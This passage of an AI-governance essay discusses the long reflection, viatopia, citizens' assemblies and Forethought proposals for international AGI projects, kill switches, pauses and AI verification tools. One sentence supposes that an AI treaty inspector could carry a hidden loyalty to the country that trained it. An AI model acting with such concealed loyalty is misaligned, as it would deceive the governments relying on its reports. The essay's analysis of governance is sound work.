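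Threats could undo the gains altogether. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whatever he does, he is worse off than if he had never met her. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if bad things matter more than good ones, as some moral views hold, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so may lose much of what they own to people who will. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied the problem closely. In talks on AI, a government that doesn't much fear a catastrophe could similarly put pressure on governments that do by threatening to race.

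Davidson and colleagues also consider a mechanism that would need no treaty. On some theories of decision-making, a person's choice is evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. Anyone who accepts this, even a dictator, has a reason to contribute to widely shared goods, because distant counterparts who reason the same way will probably contribute too. But relying on dictators to accept the theory would be rash, and a treaty does not require its members to hold any view about decision theory.

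### Persuasion in the talks on the International Criminal Court

Governments sometimes seem to persuade one another. In *The Discursive Process of Legalization*, Deitelhoff (2009) studied the negotiations that created the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The court's success surprised many observers, because its design requires states to give up a great deal of sovereignty for uncertain benefits, and major powers, particularly the United States, had opposed the plans. Governments that merely bargained over fixed interests would probably have produced something weaker. Deitelhoff argues that supporters of the court created "islands of persuasion" within the talks, where delegates discussed the merits of proposals and some governments changed their view of what they wanted.

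One of the main disputes over the International Criminal Court concerned the UN Security Council. A 1994 draft by the UN's International Law Commission would have required the Council's permission before the court could prosecute in certain conflicts the Council was dealing with. Any of the five permanent members could have used its veto to protect an ally. Singapore proposed reversing the rule so that the court could proceed unless the Council voted to suspend the case, which meant that no permanent member could stop a prosecution alone. The final statute followed this approach. Governments adopted the statute in Rome in July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions.

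This is a study of a single case, and nobody can directly observe whether a delegate has changed his mind. Britain, for example, broke with the other permanent members and accepted a more independent court, but it had elected a new government in May 1997, which may explain the change just as well as any argument. Many of the 120 governments had also wanted a strong court from the start.

The case is less encouraging for AI than it first appears. Supporters of the court could go ahead without the states they failed to persuade, and the United States, China, Russia and India are still not members. A halt to advanced AI would need at least the United States and China. Halting would also require them to give up much more than joining the court would have, so they would have stronger reasons to resist a good argument.

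### Citizens who deliberate

Ordinary citizens may find it easier than diplomats to change their minds, since they have no instructions from a ministry and their careers don't depend on the result. The best evidence comes from deliberative polls. Researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss balanced briefing papers and question experts, and then survey them again. They also survey a control group that doesn't take part.

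James Fishkin of Stanford University and his colleagues held a deliberative poll with more than 500 American voters over a long weekend in Texas in September 2019. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from about 80 per cent to about 40. Democrats became less enthusiastic about some expensive proposals from their own side. A year later, the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote.

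The control group makes this stronger evidence than a study of one negotiation. It shows that people change their minds on divisive subjects after a few days of organised discussion. It doesn't prove that they reasoned well, because some may have been adjusting their views to fit the group, and whoever writes the briefing papers has a good deal of influence.

Stanford and the technology company Meta used a similar method for AI in 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in the four countries accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. Encouragingly, people in different countries could discuss AI in this way and reach similar views. But they were discussing how products should behave, which is a much easier question than how fast companies should develop AI or who should control it.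 Meta was also free to ignore the answers.

Citizens' assemblies last longer. Organisers choose the members by lottery, and the members hear evidence over weeks or months before voting on recommendations. What happens next varies a great deal:

| Assembly | Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2016–17, 99 citizens and a judge as chair | 64% favoured legal abortion without restriction as to reasons | 66% of voters repealed the constitutional ban in 2018, and parliament legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks |
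| British Columbia, 2004, 160 citizens | A new voting system, by 146 votes to 7 | 57.7% of voters agreed in 2005, just short of the required 60%; only 39% did in 2009 |
| France, 2019–20, 150 citizens | 149 measures on climate change | President Macron rejected three at once, and the government later weakened or dropped many others |
| Global Assembly, 2021, 100 people from around the world | A declaration on the climate crisis | Organisers presented it at the COP26 summit in Glasgow, where no government had to respond |

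In the formula for *R*, an assembly greatly raises *r* for a hundred or so people whose share of influence is close to zero. It matters only if more powerful people follow its advice. Irish politicians did, perhaps because the assembly made it politically safer to act on a subject many of them had avoided for years. In British Columbia, the final decision belonged to voters, who hadn't spent most of a year studying electoral systems as the assembly's members had. The international case is the least promising, because there is no world parliament or electorate to take up a global assembly's advice. An AI treaty could give such an assembly a formal role, for instance by requiring the council to answer its recommendations in public before lifting a halt.

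### The long reflection

The long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed, is far more ambitious. It would begin once the risk of extinction was almost zero, and people would put off steps such as settling other star systems until it was over. MacAskill once imagined 10 billion people working on moral questions for 10,000 years.

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that people could not reach a long reflection without first making many of the decisions it is meant to examine. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, for example, and whether to have one is among the most important questions to reflect on. MacAskill also considered that people might enhance their own intelligence first, but they might regret that too. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore raises the possibility that it makes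 no sense to divide humanity's task into first becoming safe and then choosing its future.

Stocker also doubts that people would keep waiting. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, most of which would make sacrifices for descendants they would never meet. Whoever broke the agreement and reached the stars first might gain enormously, and as people came to expect someone to break it, they would have less reason to wait. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could keep the agreement in place. The danger is real, but this kind of collapse isn't inevitable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, two firms can sometimes keep to a safe pace because each can see the other cheating and respond, though that is harder to do once a spacecraft has left.

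Goldstein and Salib reach a similar conclusion about authoritarian controls. They suspect that the long reflection would be illiberal in practice, because a 200-year reflection would have to block even 3 per cent growth. To keep the economy from more than doubling in that time, a government would have to hold growth to about a third of a per cent a year, which is less than free markets tend to produce. They ask whether the reflection would also require bans on AI development and on settling space.

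This counts against a long reflection only if growth is irreversible in the relevant sense. The world economy has grown about a hundredfold over the last two centuries, and people kept arguing about their values, often with good results. A government could leave most of the economy alone and forbid only a few steps, such as launching self-copying spacecraft or giving a superintelligence permanent goals. Such bans restrict some people's freedom, but liberal states already ban private nuclear weapons. The objection is stronger if AI makes growth much faster, because a century's worth of change could then happen before people finished discussing it.

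MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* allows societies to experiment and compete. If people move from one society to another, that is some evidence that the second is better, whereas faster growth or higher fertility isn't. This competition would preserve some of the outside pressure that Wei Dai thinks good norms depend on. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *the long reflection as the great stagnation*, notes that MacAskill doesn't clearly prohibit economic growth, but that a ban on settling other star systems would presumably limit resources eventually.

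Hanson's worry that the reflection might never end is most serious if ending it takes a broad consensus, because a small group could then keep it going. A rule that let the reflection expire unless people renewed it would avoid this, but it would also help anyone who wanted to cut the debate short. Hanson allows, however, that people might manage to slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important actions. A ten-year limit on the largest AI training runs would be much closer to this than to the world government he fears.

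Defenders of the idea reply that 10,000 years of debate would be worthwhile if moral questions took that long to answer, because the future at stake is so much longer. They never predicted that the debate would take that long. Some now think that fast AI systems could do most of the deliberation in weeks. Stocker had considered a computer that finished in days and noted that people would still have to build it first, and might make irreversible mistakes while doing so.

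Goldstein and Salib see a further problem with handing reflection to AI. Suppose a superintelligence does millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people reject. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal. If it could only argue its case in public, as anyone else can, it might persuade hardly anyone. But people would at least still do the reflecting, and they might learn something even from an argument they didn't accept in full.

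Stocker's last objection is that there may be no answer to find. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that some good things exclude one another, as the freedom of Athens excluded the discipline of Sparta. He also notes that Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and suspects that the philosophers of a long reflection would defend whatever had made their society possible. But even without producing an answer that everybody accepts, reflection would still be worthwhile if it showed people that a plan they were about to make permanent rested on a mistake.

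### Viatopia

In 2026 MacAskill proposed a broader aim that he calls viatopia, a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks a society can prepare itself without having settled on a destination, just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. The long reflection is one version of viatopia, but there could be others in which growth continues.

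This avoids some of the objections above but is much less definite. Goldstein and Salib question the formal definition, which counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. They imagine a small group with good morals that could seize power and end democracy. The coup would have a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would bring society to 50 per cent of the best possible value. Keeping markets and democracy would bring it to 45 per cent for certain. The coup is worth only 10 per cent on average (0.2 × 50), but it offers the only chance of reaching viatopia, and Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option follows from MacAskill's view.

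The example is a good reason not to treat the threshold as a target. Someone who wanted the best future on average would reject the coup, and MacAskill's definition doesn't say that people should maximise their chance of crossing the threshold. His list also includes keeping many futures possible, which would be hard for a group that ended democracy and ruled indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that their own liberalism might be one kind of viatopia.

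Goldstein and Salib still disagree with MacAskill about how much coordination the world needs. They expect markets and elections to correct most mistakes as they arise, as happened after the Industrial Revolution, while MacAskill thinks AI may bring too many huge problems at once for societies to deal with one by one. A treaty that delayed only irreversible steps would fit both views fairly well. Its members would first have to agree on which steps are irreversible, and a government that wanted to take one would have a strong incentive to claim it was reversible.

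## Designs for coordination that protect reflection

Most proposals for gaining time without empowering unreflective actors combine a delay with a rule about who decides what happens next. A design can improve composition, room or *p*, the chance that human choice settles the outcome. The most detailed designs are in *The International AGI Project Series*, which Forethought released in January 2026 as unfinished notes from research it didn't plan to continue. The core idea is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and leave the United States in charge day to day.

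### A joint project led by democracies

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes that nine democracies together build AGI and later superintelligence. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside it, and the training would be checked to make sure the model couldn't do much AI research itself.

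Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that keep to the rules. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies' shares would carry no votes. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which values and rules the AI follows, when to release it and whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

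The first of those two conditions may not limit the United States at all. It depends on whose shares count:

| Whose shares count as votes | US share of the votes | What a two-thirds majority takes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 52% | The US with all eight other founders, or with enough later members |
| Everyone's except those of companies, which have bought the full 23% | 67.5% | The US alone |
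| Only the founders' | 77.6% | The US alone |

In the last two cases, the only check on the United States would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes this requirement, but his draft treaty text leaves it out.

The physical safeguards probably matter more than the votes, since a government that is ready to break a treaty would also ignore a vote against it. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could unlock it without six of the nine founders.

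MacAskill expects democracies to do more moral reflection, compromise and trade than autocracies would, so the plan is partly meant to improve composition. It should also create room for reflection, because a project without close rivals could stop for a few months at a time when development became dangerous. But to get well ahead, he wants the project to pay for training runs three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of a race, runs of those sizes would happen about 10 or 20 months earlier than they otherwise would. MacAskill says he would "gladly trade" an earlier AGI for more control over its development. A month of thought near the end of development may well be worth more than a month now, because people will know more about what they are deciding. Still, the public would certainly lose a year or so of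 ordinary debate, in return for pauses that the project's board might never take.

### Leaving China out

The strongest objection to the democratic coalition is that it could restart the race it is meant to end. MacAskill himself lists racing or conflict with China as a disadvantage of the coalition compared with a UN-led project. China could buy shares and join later, and he leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that more likely. If China stayed outside but stopped training the largest models, it would get cheap access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the profits, which by his formula would be a little under 1 per cent. If China refused, members would stop all AI-related trade with it.

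If the Chinese government believed superintelligence was coming, it would have to rely on that promise for its survival. It might prefer one of the drastic steps that Forethought fears from excluded countries, such as stealing the model.

To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose a treaty that includes China has an average reflection of 0.35 and a *p* of 0.6, so *R* is 0.21. A coalition whose members reflect a fifth more, at 0.42, does better only if its *p* stays above 0.5. A modest increase in the danger of losing control would therefore cancel the gain from having more reflective members.

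Defenders of the coalition reply that a project including China isn't realistic, because Washington would not accept China as a founder and a UN-led project could stall in the Security Council. They say the likely alternative is an American project that also excludes China and has no allies to restrain it. This is a good answer to people who want a UN project, but a weaker one to those who would prefer shared limits and no project at all.

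A second reply is that a coalition with most of the world's chip industry could get so far ahead that it had time to slow down. The danger would then be greatest early on, when China could still hope to win. China might also prefer a guaranteed share of enormous wealth to a race it could lose completely. *How to make the future better* suggests that China might even let the United States develop superintelligence alone in exchange for commitments to share power and benefits, if China could verify that the United States was complying.

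Such commitments are hard to make credible once one side has superintelligence. Only the founders would hold kill switches. A possible amendment would give China a switch that could stop the project but not direct it. That would give an authoritarian government a veto and a means of extortion, though no say over the AI's values.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the final phase. If the adversaries expect to be much weaker by then, they have a reason to disrupt the earlier phases.

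The members could also turn authoritarian themselves. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, suppose a democracy's leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If *n* countries would have to conspire, the chance that all their leaders want to is 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>, or 0.16 per cent for four countries.

However, the United States could make most decisions without allies, so for those *n* is 1 and the chance is still 20 per cent. The calculation also assumes that whether one leader wants autocracy is independent of whether the others do. One reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, warned about failures that happen together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a worldwide authoritarian wave in which each leader has an 80 per cent chance of wanting autocracy, and that outside the wave the chance is 13.3 per cent. Each leader's overall chance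 is still 20 per cent, but the chance that all four want autocracy is about 4 per cent, roughly 25 times what it would be if they were independent.

MacAskill replies that each member would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards to protect itself. Such safeguards work against a member that wants to rule alone, but not against several governments that have all stopped answering to their citizens and agree to divide the gains.

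### Whether interim terms get revised

A charter that reflects today's balance of power would do less harm if people could replace it after they had thought more. MacAskill's draft therefore provides for new terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. His model is Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how this worked. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5. Important decisions required 12.5 percentage points beyond the American share, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply together.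 The agreements also obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent terms. Those talks opened in February 1969, and the new terms took effect four years later. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and removed management of the system from COMSAT, the American company that had run it.

The United States gave up its majority as promised, but it had never placed much value on keeping it long term, and everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. It cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to give up later influence to make them quickly. With AGI, the US lead could grow, and it might be largest just when renegotiation came due. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may then be less willing to make the same trade. An early choice about an AI's values could also be much harder to undo than a choice of satellite.

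The UN Charter is a less encouraging precedent. Van der Merwe and Hadshar trace its basic design to an American draft of December 1943, which already included a small council with a veto for four great powers. Fifty countries signed the Charter eighteen months later. Some kind of veto was almost inevitable, since both the United States and the Soviet Union insisted on one. But France became the fifth permanent member largely because Churchill wanted another European power to balance the United States. France took some persuading to accept, and it still has its veto eighty years later.

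Smaller countries resented the great powers' position, and Finkelstein, in *Reviewing the United Nations Charter*, attributes the Charter's special review clause to their fear that the five great powers would dominate the organisation. If nobody had called a review conference within ten years, the question of calling one would go on the General Assembly's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly plus any seven members of the Security Council could then call the conference.

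When the time came, few governments pressed for a conference. According to the US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, the United States wanted a decision in principle but no conference in 1956, an election year. Britain and France were the strongest opponents outside the Soviet bloc. Many governments expected the Soviet Union to refuse to ratify any change to the veto, and some feared that a conference would only increase tensions.

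In November 1955 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a conference to review the UN Charter "at an appropriate time". Its *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) records that the committee was still meeting twelve years later, when the Soviet delegate saw no justification for a review. *Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the conference has still not taken place after 71 years, though Brazil, India and South Africa called for one in 2024.

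All five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, so the countries that benefit from the old terms can block new ones. They have sometimes agreed to share a little power. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five ratified the change by 1965. Ryan thinks the many newly independent members led them to reconsider. The permanent members have kept their veto, but governments have also changed the Charter's effect without amending it, for instance by no longer treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto.

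MacAskill's plan has the same weakness as the Charter. Amending the treaty is a major decision, and the United States could always block an amendment with its 52 per cent of the shares. If the permanent terms needed the same majority, the United States could keep the interim terms by rejecting every alternative.

*How to make the future better* recommends that new global institutions lapse unless their members renew them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution should expire after 19 years. But when an AGI project expires, its data centres and model remain, and whoever physically controls them is in the best position to dictate what happens next. An expiry date would therefore need kill switches and a divided model to back it up.

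### A convention when AI reaches a threshold

MacAskill has also proposed a plan that doesn't require countries to build anything together. A panel of experts, guided by benchmarks, investment figures and economic data, would decide when the world had entered an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including its own. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't try to steal American models.

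The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once armies and police forces no longer need people. Forethought argues for handling these together because they affect one another. Combining them would also allow trades, since a government that cares most about digital beings could give way on space.

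The aim is to make time for deliberation when it would be most useful. By then the warning signs would be clearer, AI could help with the drafting, and other countries' threats could still influence the United States. But a month is short. The UN Charter took a year and a half from the first full American draft, and the renegotiation of Intelsat took four years. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a one-month pause would add less than 6 per cent. Delegates could do little more than choose between texts that others had already written. MacAskill expects much of the work to happen beforehand, as it often does with national constitutions, and hopes the delegates would extend the convention if they needed more time.

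The plan does little for composition, because for political reasons the United States would probably still make the final decisions. The United States might also ignore the treaties once it was far stronger than everyone else. MacAskill answers that it might keep its word, or that the treaties could require all further development to take place in an international project, which would bring back the problems of the joint project.

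Timing could also defeat the plan. A leader less than a month ahead would be reluctant to stop. If the takeoff lasted only weeks, the delegates might arrive too late. Companies that knew the benchmarks might withhold results that would trigger the pause. One reader worried instead that everyone would wait for an explosion that never came and neglect dangers that built up gradually.

### Limits on only the most dangerous capabilities

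A broad ban on large training runs also stops people from building AI that could help them think. The treaty to prevent superintelligence and most proposals for a joint project have this drawback. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests a narrower rule. An international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a size threshold and are meant to produce AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

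MacAskill singles out AI research because he thinks it drives most of the other dangers. Once AI can do all AI research, progress could become extremely fast, and a small lead could become decisive. Companies could keep improving what he calls "artificial wisdom", meaning AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, deal-making and teaching. Governments could encourage this with grants, prizes and promises to buy the results.

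If it worked, this design would leave more room for reflection than any of the others, because people would have more time and better help. It creates no council whose seats people could fight over, although somebody would still have to audit the companies. Outsiders would have less reason to race because they would get useful AI without building their own.

MacAskill thinks governments could enforce the rule because only a few companies can afford such large runs. Auditors could test a model at intervals during training, and some could work inside the company. He compares the rule to financial fraud law, which works even though nobody can define every kind of fraud in advance. The comparison fits a company that knowingly cheats, but a model can also acquire an ability that nobody intended.

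The main weakness, which a reader raised, is that it is unclear where the line between approved and forbidden models would fall. A model that weighs evidence well enough to forecast wars or examine an ethical argument may also be good at planning experiments on AI. Even after a model is approved, other people could retrain it to do what the rule forbids. MacAskill admits that these problems may be too hard to solve. The longer companies rely on AI for their own research before any rule exists, the more they would have to give up once it took effect.

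Better tools would also do little for people who use AI advisers only to pursue their existing aims, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many to do.

### AI tools for negotiation and verification

Tools that help people reach agreements could support any of these designs. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* describes systems that might simulate thousands of hours of bargaining and test a vast number of deals before proposing one. Other systems could check whether each side was keeping an agreement, or search confidential data for a specific threat without exposing the rest. An AI inspector could read all of a data centre's records and report only whether anyone had broken the rules. That would reduce one of the main drawbacks of enforcement, the access it gives foreign officials.

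Early trials are modestly encouraging. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported testing an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their views on a political question, and the system drafted a group statement, which it revised after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. In 2025 researchers at MIT published the results of a competition in which AI agents held well over 100,000 negotiations with one another. Agents with a warm manner did well overall, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share of the value.

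Neither trial involved diplomats with secret instructions, or governments that stood to lose a war. The MIT result also suggests how these tools could worsen composition, since a government with a better negotiating agent may get more. 80,000 Hours warns that such tools could help a group seize power, and wants many institutions to have access to them. It still expects them to do more good than harm, because it thinks most bad decisions come from misunderstanding and failed cooperation, and few from malice. That is plausible for most users, but less reassuring about the few governments whose decisions would matter most here.

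Verification tools also work only if both sides trust the AI inspector. If one country trained it, the other would reasonably suspect a hidden loyalty. When the goal is reflection rather than bargaining, a mediator that drafts a statement and invites criticism is more promising.

### Narrow agreements between independent powers

In the opposite approach, many countries and companies would keep their own AI and agree only on specific limits, with no central authority. Dukakis favoured something like this in his reply to MacAskill and Hadshar, arguing that global governance should be able to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible.

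*How to make the future better* gives some examples. The United States and China could each promise to cap the new generating capacity they build each year. Countries could limit how many chips they produce, or agree not to claim resources in space for now. America's allies could build more of the chip industry themselves, so that no single country could do without the rest. The November understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI is a limit of this kind.

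These agreements depend on each side seeing what the other does and responding. In an invented case, a country earns 3 a month while both sides hold back, 5 while it cheats unnoticed, and 1 once both are racing. Let *δ* be the chance each month that the rivalry is still open, with no side having already won for good. If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* months, holding back pays as long as

$$\delta^k \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

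*δ* can be as low as 0.5 if the other side notices a violation within a month, but must be at least 0.89 if noticing takes six months. Power stations are easy to see from space, so limits on them could survive a fairly unstable rivalry. A better training method is much easier to hide, and a fast takeoff also lowers *δ*. The approach is therefore weakest when progress comes mainly from software.

This design does less to address the race than the others would if they worked. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors usually increase the danger, so building up more independent AI powers could lower *p* even as it protects against a single dictator. But limits like these give no government a permanent seat, and a country can withdraw from one that turns out badly while the others stay in force.

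### How the designs compare

The table compares each design with an open race between American and Chinese developers.

| Design | Composition | Room | Chance that human choice settles the outcome | Chance to revise the terms later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project of democracies | Small gain if allies can really restrain Washington | Mixed: time to pause near the end, but AGI comes sooner | Mixed: fewer rivals inside, perhaps a more desperate one outside | Poor: Washington can block amendments |
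| Convention with a one-month pause | Little change: Washington probably keeps the final say | Small gain | Small gain | Good if the treaties expire |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities only | Little change | Large gain if the line holds | Large gain if the line holds | Fair: auditors can adjust the line |
| AI tools for negotiation and verification | Unclear: depends on who has the best tools | Moderate gain | Small gain | Little change |
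| Narrow agreements between independent powers | Little change | Small gain | Unclear: some restraint, but more competitors | Good: members can leave one at a time |

Only a few of these entries follow from the terms of the proposals: Washington's power to block amendments to the joint project, its final say at the convention, and the one-month length of the pause. The two trials slightly support the entry on room for AI tools, though neither tested governments. The other entries, including all those about *p*, are judgements. The two large gains for selective limits are the most doubtful because they assume that auditors can distinguish a model that helps people deliberate from one that can automate AI research.
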